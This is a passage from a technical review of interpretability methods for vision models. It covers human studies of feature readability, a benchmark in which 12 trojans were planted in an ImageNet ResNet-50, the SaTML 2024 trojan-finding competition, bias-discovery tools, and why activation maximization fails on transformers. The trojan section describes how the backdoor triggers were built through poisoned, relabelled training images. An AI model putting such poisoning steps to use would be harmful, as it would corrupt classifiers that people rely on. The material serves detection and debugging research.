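where q₊ and q₋ are the strongly and weakly activating test images, and p is the estimated probability of a correct choice. The score is the average of p over 20 trials. For example, if q₊ has similarities of 0.6 to E₊ and 0.3 to E₋, and q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45, then the Δ values are 0.3 and −0.1, and p is sigmoid(2.5), or 0.92. The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. But cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so p could then never exceed about 0.65, while the published scores reach 0.99.

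The score agrees well with the human data, with a correlation of 0.98 between machine and human averages across the models of the 2023 study. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in 30 responses allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and 236 people did the task on them. People were most accurate on the units predicted to be easy, less accurate on random units, and least accurate on the units predicted to be hard.

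Across 835 models, units were on average less interpretable in models that classified better, and the same trade-off appeared within individual models as they trained. The nine models in the human study had shown no such relation when photographs were used as references.

This score still measures only whether photographs from one extreme of a unit's activation range look alike. Because Δ(q₋) counts as much as Δ(q₊), a unit can get a good score even if only its weakly activating images resemble one another, which is another form of the elimination strategy. The high correlation with human scores may come partly from people and DreamSim using the same shortcut. A two-choice trial does at least have a correct answer, unlike the clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

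### Foundation models, tested without the shortcut

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants first see a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps of where it is active in those photographs. In one task, participants then click where they think the feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. Neither task has a second image that participants could rule out to find the answer.

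The units are SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on class labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are all Base-size. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The location score compares each click with a heat map of the photograph, and a score of 50 means the click was no better than an average place. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the regions that activate the feature, where chance is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

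| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the first three measures. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though these had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so confidence was again a poor guide to understanding. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on other vision tasks. It was higher for models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions, which may explain why DINOv3, whose training protects local features, did better than DINOv2.

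Some of the gap may arise because Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, which probably favors models trained on class labels. The correlations are also based on only six models.

The study extends the 2023 result to models trained with newer methods, but not to larger ones. The biggest networks in both studies have fewer than 90 million parameters, while the largest DINOv3 has 6.7 billion. Participants always saw the MACO image together with photographs and heat maps, so the results don't show how much the MACO image contributed.

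### Pathologists and class images

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) showed experts optimized images from a larger transformer as a test. The model, UNI, is a 24-block vision transformer trained on images of stained tissue. The researchers froze it, trained a linear classifier on top and maximized each class logit for 8,192 steps with the Fourier parameterization.

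Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real scans and optimized images as one of nine types of colorectal tissue or as uncertain. This is harder than choosing between two images. Gustav and colleagues measured the pathologists' agreement using Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Images of the nine tissue types | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|
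| Real scans | 0.75 |
| Class visualizations | 0.31 |
| Activation atlas | 0.58 |

If the pathologists had used all nine labels equally often, these values would mean that two of them agreed on about 78 percent of the scans but only 39 percent of the class visualizations. Fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour tissue stayed recognizable. The pathologists often disagreed about connective tissue and smooth muscle, which both contain long, thin cells and stain a similar pink. Agreement was lower still for eleven types of cancer, and the pathologists labelled some images of breast cancer as kidney cancer.

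Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity to the difficulty of the categories, since pathologists also disagree more about real scans of similar cancers. This difficulty can't explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, because the tissue types were the same in both cases. The classifier also labelled 92 percent of real tissue patches correctly, so the model can separate these types even though its class visualizations don't show the difference clearly.

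The activation atlas suggests that maximization is part of the problem. Gustav and colleagues grouped real patches with similar activations in block 14 and optimized an image to reproduce each group's average activation. The pathologists agreed on these images more often than on images that maximized a logit, much as people found VITAL's images easier to name than MACO's. The comparison with the logit images is loose, because the atlas uses an earlier layer and its images are not spread evenly over the nine tissue types. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since all four people could agree on the wrong tissue.

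## Finding planted trojans and other flaws in ImageNet classifiers

The human tests measure how well people predict a unit's activation, but nobody knows in advance what a picture of an ordinary unit should show. With a planted trojan, the correct answer is known, because whoever plants it chooses which trigger in the image forces which output. An investigator who sees only the synthesized images should be able to name the trigger, and the name is easy to check. Trojans also resemble the flaws that are hardest to find in practice, because a test set without the trigger does not reveal them.

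### Twelve trojans in a ResNet-50

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it for two epochs on ImageNet with some of the training images altered. This lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points.

| Kind | Trigger and forced class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98 |
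| Style | Jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100 |
| Natural feature | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; donut → spoonbill | 31–43 |

For the patch trojans, the researchers pasted a 64 by 64 pixel picture into one in every 3,000 images and changed the label. They blurred the edges of each patch so that the network couldn't learn to detect a sharp border instead. For the style trojans, they repainted the whole image in the style of the trigger. For the natural feature trojans, they left the pixels unchanged and used a detector to find photographs that already contained the trigger, such as a fork. They relabelled roughly 850 of these photographs per trigger, or about one in every 1,500 training images.

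Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image, and the other half work only on images of one source class. For the second group, the training data also included images of other classes with the trigger added and their labels unchanged, so that the network would learn to respond to the trigger only in the source class.

### How the tools construct a trigger

Casper and colleagues compared nine tools. Each tool started from the class that the trojan makes the classifier predict, so the investigator already knew which class to examine. For each trojan, the team made 100 images with each tool and kept the ten that scored best on that tool's own objective.

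Several of the tools insert a pattern into photographs. If x is a photograph, p the pattern and m a mask with values between 0 and 1, the altered image is

```
x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p
```

and the optimizer looks for a p that makes the network assign x′ to the forced class for many different photographs. The tools differ mainly in how they restrict p:

- **Trigger reconstruction (TABOR)** penalizes the size and norm of the pattern, because it assumes that the trigger is small.
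- **Adversarial patches** are small squares whose pixels the optimizer adjusts while the patch moves to random places and undergoes random transformations, under a total variation penalty.
- **Generator-based perturbations**, which Casper and colleagues call robust feature-level adversaries, change the internal activations of an image generator, so the patch has to look like something the generator can draw. A new variant fine-tunes the generator itself, which then produces a whole family of patches.
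- **SNAFUE**, also new, uses the generator's patches only as a guide and searches a collection of real images for similar ones.

The other four tools use ordinary feature visualization. They maximize either the logit of the forced class or ten neurons in the layer before it, using either the Fourier parameterization or a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours smooth shapes.

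### What people recognized

Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine tools together. For each trojan, they chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing gives 12.5 percent. Casper and colleagues report the share of correct answers for each trojan, and averaging those shares within each kind gives this table:

| Correct answers (%) | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
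|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Perturbed generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

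The Fourier method, which gave good pictures on GoogLeNet, did no better than guessing. But the CPPN images maximize the same logits of the same network, and 97 percent of people recognized the smiley emoji trigger in them. So the logit does respond to the trigger, and the Fourier search failed to find it. The software may be partly at fault, since some runs for inner neurons failed and returned blank grey images.

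Visualizing inner neurons worked less well than visualizing the logit. Casper and colleagues attribute this to triggers usually being represented by several neurons together, and to many of the images showing things unrelated to the trigger. The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on validation photographs and kept the ten neurons that raised the forced class most. A neuron that is active only when the smiley is present has zero activation on nearly all those photographs, so doubling it there changes nothing.

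Results for individual trojans varied widely, even between similar tools. With the perturbed generator, 98 percent of people identified the fork, but only 1 percent did with the fine-tuned generator. For the strawberry patch, the figures were 10 percent with the perturbed generator and 69 percent with the fine-tuned one. Combining the tools gave the best average, though it was not significantly better than the perturbed generator alone.

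None of the tools reliably revealed the style trojans. A likely reason is that a style changes the whole image, while patches and objects are local. Alternatively, people may be unable to recognize these triggers in any form. Showing people photographs repainted in the jaguar style, which activate the trojan almost every time, would distinguish these explanations.

The score expected from random guessing is also an unreliable baseline. None of the 100 people recognized the jellybean trigger in the fine-tuned generator's images. Random guessing would produce that result only about once in 600,000 tries, so the images must have looked like one of the wrong options. Uninformative images can also score above chance. TABOR's images for the style trojans were essentially noise, yet 45 percent of people chose jellybeans correctly, perhaps because speckle looks more like jellybeans than like the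 alternatives. Casper and colleagues suspect that multiple choice inflated some of TABOR's scores in this way.

Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the same questions, by comparing the embedding of each synthesized image with those of the eight options. CLIP's confidence in the right option, averaged over the 12 trojans, was at most 21 percent for every tool. This isn't quite the same measure as the share of people who answered correctly. For most tools, CLIP also judged the ten images one at a time and the researchers averaged the results, whereas people saw all ten together and could look for what they had in common.

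### Attribution maps on the same trojans

Attribution maps can reveal a trigger only if the investigator already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images that contained patch triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same trojans, and correlated each map with the true outline of the patch.

Most of the methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

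Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution maps with less information. The comparison is indirect, because people judged the synthesized images, while the maps were scored by their correlation with the trigger's outline. A map that highlighted only the eyes of a smiley trigger would score low, though a person might find it helpful.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

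The organizers then invited others to beat the record of 49 percent. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and offered $4,000 for the best new method. It also offered $1,000 for each of four secret natural feature trojans in the same network, which entrants could look for by any means.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes four new methods. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of the fine-tuned generator. Hayden Moore and colleagues came second with FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words with CLIP, and turns both into a cleaner image with a diffusion model. Angus Nicolson came third with TextCAVs, which produces words instead of pictures. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow came fourth with Prototype Generation, a form of feature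 visualization.

These were the guesses for the secret trojans, including those from a fifth entrant, who used SNAFUE:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
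| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

The guesses in italics are wrong, but some make sense. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. Many legitimate features can raise a classifier's score for a class, so a search for whatever raises that score can return one of these features instead of the trigger.

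Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the logit tended to hide the trojan behind stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary photographs. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but their images still showed this tendency. They also leave the image almost unconstrained, because they worry that stronger restrictions would produce sensible-looking pictures that misrepresent the network. FEUD and Yun's method address the problem by penalizing triggers that resemble the forced class.

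Both entries that found all four secret trojans compared the network with one that had no trojans. TextCAVs trains a linear map from CLIP's embedding space to the classifier's activation space, so any phrase can be turned into a direction in the classifier's activations. If v is the direction for "carrot" and ∇ is the gradient of the drum logit with respect to the same activations, the dot product v · ∇ estimates how much moving the activations toward "carrot" would raise the logit. Nicolson calculated this for a long list of concepts in both networks and ranked the concepts by the difference. "Drumstick" should raise the drum logit in both networks, so the difference should be small, while "carrot" should raise it only in the trojaned one. Yun and colleagues used the clean network to see which classes the trojan had caused the model to confuse, and used this to help choose among their patches.

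FEUD's captions correctly describe some trojans but not all. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) lists a caption about a fork on a plate for the fork trojan and one about three donuts for the donut trojan, but the caption for the apple trojan describes someone holding a blue and green object.

After the competition, the organizers concluded that several methods could help people find patch and natural feature trojans, but that style trojans remained elusive.

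### Flaws that nobody planted

SNAFUE can also search for mistakes that a classifier learned by itself. Casper and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18. One of their findings was that pasting a picture of a young child onto a photograph of a tandem bicycle can make the network call it a tricycle. The search goes as follows:

1. Use the perturbed generator to make ten synthetic patches that turn tandem bicycles into "tricycle".
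2. Record the activations that each patch causes in the network's second-to-last layer, and do the same for 265,457 real images.
3. Reduce the weight of any activation that varies a lot among the ten patches, so that the search concentrates on what they share.
4. Take the 300 real images most similar to the synthetic patches, leaving out any for which "tricycle" is among the network's top ten guesses.
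5. Paste each of them at random places into 50 tandem bicycle photographs and keep the ten that raise the probability of "tricycle" most.

A person then looks at the ten images and says what they have in common. In step 3, an activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the patches has a relative variation of 0.25, so its weight is 0.75. If the standard deviation exceeds the mean, the weight is zero.

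Casper and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the dataset, presumably because tricycle photographs often show children. They attribute other cases, such as the network's confusion of black and white birds with killer whales, to how it represents things.

They repeated the search for each of the 1,000 classes, pairing it with each of the five classes the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 real images this returned, 6.9 percent caused the intended mistake on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4 percent of pieces cut from images of the forced class. The method was much weaker between unrelated classes. When they tried to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 real images worked on half of the photographs.

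These figures probably overstate the flaws somewhat. The pasted image covers about 15 percent of the photograph and may hide part of the bicycle. The success rate subtracts mistakes the network makes on the unaltered photograph, but not those that any pasted image would cause. ImageNet also has only 50 validation photographs per class, so apparently the same photographs served both to select the patches and to score them. One could address both problems by pasting pictures of adults as well and using new photographs of tandem bicycles.

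SNAFUE can also miss flaws that it is capable of finding. Casper and colleagues added the four planted patch triggers to the collection of real images, and the search returned the true trigger among its top ten images in only two of the four cases. In another case, the ten patches that made the classifier mistake a redbone (a hunting dog) for a vizsla had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and grass in common, so it was unclear which of these mattered.

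### Bias reports from generated images

A person still has to interpret SNAFUE's images. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images from words, which makes the result easier to describe, and uses a language model to interpret them.

DEXTER starts from a sentence with blanks, of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". The language model BERT fills in the blanks, Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into an image, and the classifier scores the image for the class under study. DEXTER uses gradient descent to adjust a single learned vector at the start of BERT's input, so that BERT fills the blanks with words whose images score higher. The gradient was often too weak by the time it reached BERT, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss that rewards BERT for repeating the words that have worked best on average so far. The process takes about ten minutes per class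 on three high-end graphics cards.

To report on bias in a class, DEXTER generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini describes each image in a sentence, and a second instance of the model reads the descriptions and writes a report that must include a verdict on whether the class is biased.

They evaluated the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In half of the classes, human annotators had marked all five of the network's strongest features as spurious. In "dog sled", for instance, none of the five shows a sled. In the other half, all five were core features of the object. The scores are the number of images out of 100 that the classifier assigned to the class:

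| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 |

For the core classes, the class name alone works almost as well as DEXTER. For the spurious classes, DEXTER scores 20 points higher, as one would expect if the optimized words name the surroundings that the network relies on. But this gain is only suggestive, because each group has only 15 classes and the scores for the two prompts vary between classes by 31 to 39 points.

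The clearest evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that mostly shows water birds on water and land birds on land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, none of which describes a bird. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the dataset's images into groups and trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for ordinary training. They call DEXTER data-free, which is true of the search for words, but this repair needs the images.

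The bias reports are less convincing. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers on FairFace, a dataset of faces, to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One had balanced training data. They planted a bias in the other by including too many men among the young and too many women among the old, so the right answer is known here too. For the balanced classifier, the report on the younger class correctly found no significant bias. For the biased one, it mentioned a "slight focus" on men, but only after listing biases towards certain skin tones and idealized facial features, which nobody had planted. Those could be real properties of the classifier, or they could come from the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to generate.

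People rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average, but Carnemolla and colleagues had told the raters about the biases in the data, so the ratings don't show whether a reader could have discovered the bias from the report. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to ones that the same language model wrote from real training images. But two reports on the same age group with the same prescribed structure would probably be similar anyway. Comparing each report with the one for the other classifier would show how much of the 0.90 reflects the bias.

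### From planted triggers to natural flaws

A planted trigger is easier to find than a natural flaw in several ways. Networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be much harder. The investigator also knew which class was affected and chose from eight options that included the right one. In the competition, entrants could compare the network with a clean version, which doesn't exist for a flaw that was there from the start. If every network trained on ImageNet has learned to associate children with tricycles, comparing two of them will not reveal the association.

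Whether people find a trojan seems to depend less on the strength of the association than on whether the tool can draw the trigger. People found the natural feature trojans most easily, even though these worked on less than half of the images that contained the trigger. They did not find the style trojans, which were almost perfectly reliable. A generator trained on photographs of objects is good at drawing forks and sandwiches, so it should also be good at finding natural flaws that involve objects. It gives much less assurance about flaws that involve texture, lighting or the grain of a particular camera. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* calls the benchmark a "basic sanity check", which seems right, because failing it is a reason to doubt a tool, while passing it shows only that the tool is ready for harder tests.

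The trojan benchmark and the competition studied only convolutional networks, though they used CLIP as a judge and as a component of some tools. Carnemolla and colleagues went slightly further by also using DEXTER to sort ImageNet classes into biased and unbiased ones for a ViT. It is uncertain whether the benchmark's ranking of tools would hold for a transformer, especially for the Fourier method, which already failed here on a ResNet-50.

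Repeating the benchmark on a ViT would also test the newer methods in a way their own evaluations don't. MACO's fixed spectrum doesn't prevent it from producing a smiley face. EnergyDPS could probably produce a fork, but its generator was trained on ImageNet, which may contain no emoji. VITAL's default loss ignores the logit, so it would almost certainly miss the trojan if its reference photographs showed ordinary bullfrogs.

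## Why transformers and very large models resist activation maximization

In the trojan tests, the Fourier method failed on a ResNet-50, which has no attention, but optimizing CPPN images for the same logit revealed a trigger. Attention therefore can't be the only obstacle, and a network that looks unreadable with one search method may be readable with another.

The explanations so far are incomplete. Optimized images contain far more fine detail than photographs, but this describes the failure and does not explain why the gradient produces it. Narrow layers represent many concepts with few coordinates, but class logits, which have one label each, fail too. The image that most activates a unit can differ from the images that typically activate it, but this is as true of GoogLeNet as of a ViT. Other explanations involve the network's sensitivity to tiny changes, its patches, token pooling,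 stray tokens in its feature maps, and its depth.

### Sensitivity to tiny changes

The gradient of an ordinary classifier's logit points partly along the tiny changes behind adversarial examples, so gradient ascent adds them to the image. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such changes by training on the worst nearby version of each photograph:

```
min over θ of  E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]
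```

Here x is a photograph, y its label, θ the network's weights, and δ a change to x no larger than ε. For small ε, the inner maximum is roughly loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. Training therefore penalizes large gradients, and it keeps a component of the gradient only if that component helps classification enough to offset the penalty.

Suppose a gradient has a component of 3 along a change in the object's shape and 4 along a faint texture. Its length is 5, so an ascent step of length 1 moves the image 0.6 along the shape change and 0.8 along the texture. If training removes the texture component, the whole step changes the shape. This argument is only a heuristic, and *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) calls the exact principles behind the relationship unclear.

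If sensitivity causes the failure, an adversarially trained network should give readable images under plain gradient ascent. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) on two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They maximized single coordinates of the second-to-last layer without regularization. The robust network gave easily recognizable features, and a coordinate showed the same concept whether the run started from a photograph or from noise. The ordinary network's activations also rose easily, but the images often still resembled their starting points or showed abstract patterns.

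They also searched for images whose second-to-last-layer activations match those of a target photograph. With the ordinary network, a photograph needed only a tiny change to match an unrelated target. With the robust network, it had to change by much more than the ε used in training to even come close. The two networks have the same depth and the same residual connections, so the difference must come from training.

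### Robust transformers

The closest test on a transformer without any image prior is in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022). They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from random noise towards randomly chosen classes, using an adversarially trained XCiT-S12, a transformer variant with 26 million parameters. The image for "small white", a butterfly, showed a white butterfly shape with a black spot, and the image for "pot" showed the rim of a pot and some plants. An ordinary XCiT produced nothing meaningful.

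To measure the effect, they attacked 5,000 photographs to move each one away from its class, then gave only the added change to three other classifiers. The classifiers had the photograph's class among their top five guesses for 40 to 50 percent of the changes made by attacking the robust XCiT, 37 to 45 percent for a robust ResNet-50, and less than 1 percent for the ordinary networks. Random guessing would give 0.5 percent.

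Unlike a plain ViT, XCiT mixes feature channels instead of patches in its main attention layers, passes information between neighbouring patches through 3 by 3 convolutions, and produces its first tokens with overlapping convolutions. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a robust DeiT-S, which is much closer to a plain ViT, but they show class images only for XCiT and the ResNet.

*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, a plain transformer, on adversarial images. Each image was changed by an L2 distance of at most 1.5, or about 1/255 per colour value if spread evenly. The fine-tuned encoder's input gradients were visibly related to the caption, unlike those of the ordinary encoder. To measure the benefit, Ganz and Elad drew pictures for 100 prompts by optimizing a set of curves, then used two other CLIP models to pick the right prompt for each picture, a test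 where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

| Correct prompt (%) | Ordinary CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentations, ConvNeXt as judge | 2 | 19 |
| No augmentations, ViT-H/14 as judge | 1 | 32 |
| Augmentations, ConvNeXt as judge | 31 | 52 |
| Augmentations, ViT-H/14 as judge | 70 | 72 |

Robust training helps most when nothing else constrains the optimization. With augmentations, one judge saw almost no difference between the encoders, so augmentations and robust training seem to suppress some of the same patterns. Ganz and Elad then optimized pixels directly for 1,000 steps, using random crops and other augmentations but no total variation penalty or generator. The robust encoder produced recognizable scenes even when optimization started from noise.

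So a robust transformer can give readable images with few priors, at least for classes and captions, though neither study visualizes a transformer's hidden units. Later results also suggest that robustness helps. The 2025 study of robust CLIP models got recognizable subjects with a simple recipe, and an adversarially trained ViT was among the networks whose accentuated images controlled macaque neurons most consistently.

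### What robustness leaves unexplained

GoogLeNet was not adversarially trained either, yet the 2017 recipe works on it. Sensitivity to tiny changes could explain why ViTs are harder to visualize than GoogLeNet only if ViTs were more sensitive, and the evidence for that is weak. Debenedetti and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which ordinary ViTs resisted very small perturbations better than convolutional networks did, but strong attacks reduced the accuracy of both to zero.

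*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) suggests that ViTs rely less on fine detail. Its pictures of first-block features show clear edges for ResNets and hardly any for ViT-B/16. However, the paper enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels per side so that the feature maps would have the same size. Each 16-pixel patch then covered the equivalent of only 2 by 2 pixels of the image the ResNets received, too little to contain much of an edge. The pictures are therefore weak evidence about a ViT at its normal resolution.

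Robust training is also an awkward remedy because, as with counterfactual images, the result explains a different model. Milder robust training may keep the model closer to the original. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found that networks trained with a small ε had readable gradients even though they were not very robust, and that their accuracy on ordinary images was comparable to that of standard networks. The link may also run the other way, since Ganz and Elad report that *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) made classifiers robust by training them to have readable gradients.

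Randomized smoothing leaves the weights alone. It replaces the network's output with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

```
f_smooth(x) = E [ f(x + n) ],   n ~ N(0, σ²I)
```

Ganz and Elad found that smoothing made the gradients of the ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 more readable, but less so than adversarial fine-tuning did. The noise that Ghiasi and colleagues added when visualizing feed-forward neurons has much the same effect as smoothing, so their success may come partly from visualizing a smoothed version of each neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues failed to get readable images without that noise, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody in these studies compared the smoothed neurons with the originals on photographs.

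### The patch grid

A ViT reads each patch through one linear map, so the gradient that reaches the pixels of patch p is

```
gradient on patch p = Eᵀ g_p
```

where E is the patch-embedding matrix and g_p is the gradient at the patch's token. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch border get their updates from different tokens, and nothing in this step makes the updates match. In a network with overlapping filters, neighbouring pixels share most of the filter positions that read them. If all tokens of a ViT-B/16 had the same gradient, the update would repeat every 16 pixels, which puts its energy at multiples of 14 waves across the image.

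Several observations are consistent with this. Ganz and Elad describe strong blockiness in the gradients of the ordinary ViT-B/32 and attribute it to the architecture. The changes that Zhu and Cangelosi made to a ViT's input also show a grid, but they allowed larger changes for the ViT than for ResNet50V2 and amplified both tenfold for display, which could make any pattern easier to see in the ViT. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports, as a qualitative observation, fine texture aligned with the attention windows in gradient maps of Swin.

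The same study's Grad-CAM heat maps also show square blocks, but these appear because Grad-CAM enlarges a 7 by 7 map by a factor of 32. Heat maps for two other transformers, which lack Swin's shifted windows, show the blocks too, so it is worth checking whether a block pattern comes from the model or the visualization method.

Patch size may also matter. When Ganz and Elad repeated their adversarial fine-tuning on ViT-B/16, the images had more artifacts than those from ViT-B/32. They suspect this is because smaller patches let the optimizer make finer changes, though a 16-pixel grid also has twice as many borders in each direction. They judged the images by eye after a short training run.

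Randomly shifting the image is the obvious way to keep patch borders from always falling in the same places. Shifts of up to 32 pixels in either direction cover 65 positions along each axis, so on a 16-pixel grid one alignment comes up five times and each of the other 15 comes up four times. Over many steps, the borders fall almost evenly across the image. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to pixel-level predictions by averaging a fixed model's outputs over several grid offsets. It treats the grid as a source of aliasing distinct from the downsampling in convolutional networks, but doesn't study the gradients used in activation maximization.

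The patch grid is probably not the main cause of unreadable images. The 2017 recipe already shifts the image enough to cover every alignment with the grid, and Fel and colleagues report that it fails on a ViT however many augmentations they add. The ordinary XCiT has no sharp patch borders at its input, and its images were still meaningless. Overlapping patches alone are therefore not enough to make the images readable, but that run used no regularization, so XCiT might behave differently under the full recipe.

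### Pooling and repeated motifs

Maximizing the sum of a unit's values over all tokens favors images that repeat a motif. Averaging a convolutional channel over positions has the same effect, so this repetition can't by itself explain why transformers are harder to visualize.

Attention could add a reward of its own, depending on how strongly a query matches the motif. Suppose a head reads from 196 patches, k of which show the motif. Their keys score s against the query and their value is 1, while every other patch has score 0 and value 0. The output is

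```
output = k·eˢ / ( k·eˢ + 196 − k )
```

With s = 3, one copy gives 0.09 and ten copies give 0.52, so repeating the motif helps. With s = 10, a single copy already gives 0.99, and further copies add almost nothing. Global attention can therefore behave like an average, which encourages repetition, or like a maximum, which does not. This section leaves open which behavior the heads of trained ViTs are closer to under activation maximization.

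The available comparison is some evidence against attention as the cause of repeated motifs. Of the four networks Zhu and Cangelosi tested, the small convolutional MobileNet produced logit images with clusters of repeated ladybugs and butterflies, and the ViT did not. MobileNet averages its last feature map over all positions before computing the logits, which may explain the repetition, but ResNet50V2 also averages and gave sharply separated shapes. Zhu and Cangelosi did not vary the pooling within one network. In a ViT, one could do this by maximizing the same hidden unit at one token, at a few tokens and at all of them, with everything else fixed.

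Repetition is also a less serious problem than noise. A reader can still tell from an image of twenty ladybugs that the logit responds to ladybugs, although the image gives a false impression of how many are needed to activate it.

### Artifact tokens and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that some patch tokens in supervised and self-supervised ViTs have unusually large norms. These tokens appear mostly in uninformative background areas and carry little information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses them for internal computation. Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training for the model to use instead.

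*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the result on other architectures. Two of the original claims it lists are that the artifacts are the tokens with the top 2 percent of norms and that they arise in models with more than 300 million parameters.

The link between artifact tokens and activation maximization is conjecture. Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream has a value of 50 at 4 of 196 tokens and a value of 1 at the rest. The four tokens supply 200 of the total of 392. An optimizer that maximizes the sum could gain a lot by creating more such tokens, and the image patches at those positions would be poor evidence of what the coordinate normally represents. Feed-forward neurons should be less affected, because layer normalization rescales every token before it reaches them. But rescaling doesn't change a token's direction, so an artifact token could still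 activate a neuron that responds to that direction.

If the size threshold holds, artifact tokens can't explain the failures on ViT-B/16, which is well below it. They would matter for models from about ViT-Large upwards. Later work also disputes how much the norm explains:

- *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) defines an artifact as a background patch whose features wrongly resemble the CLS token. It finds that registers reduce the number of high-norm tokens, but that high norm is not the root cause of these artifacts.
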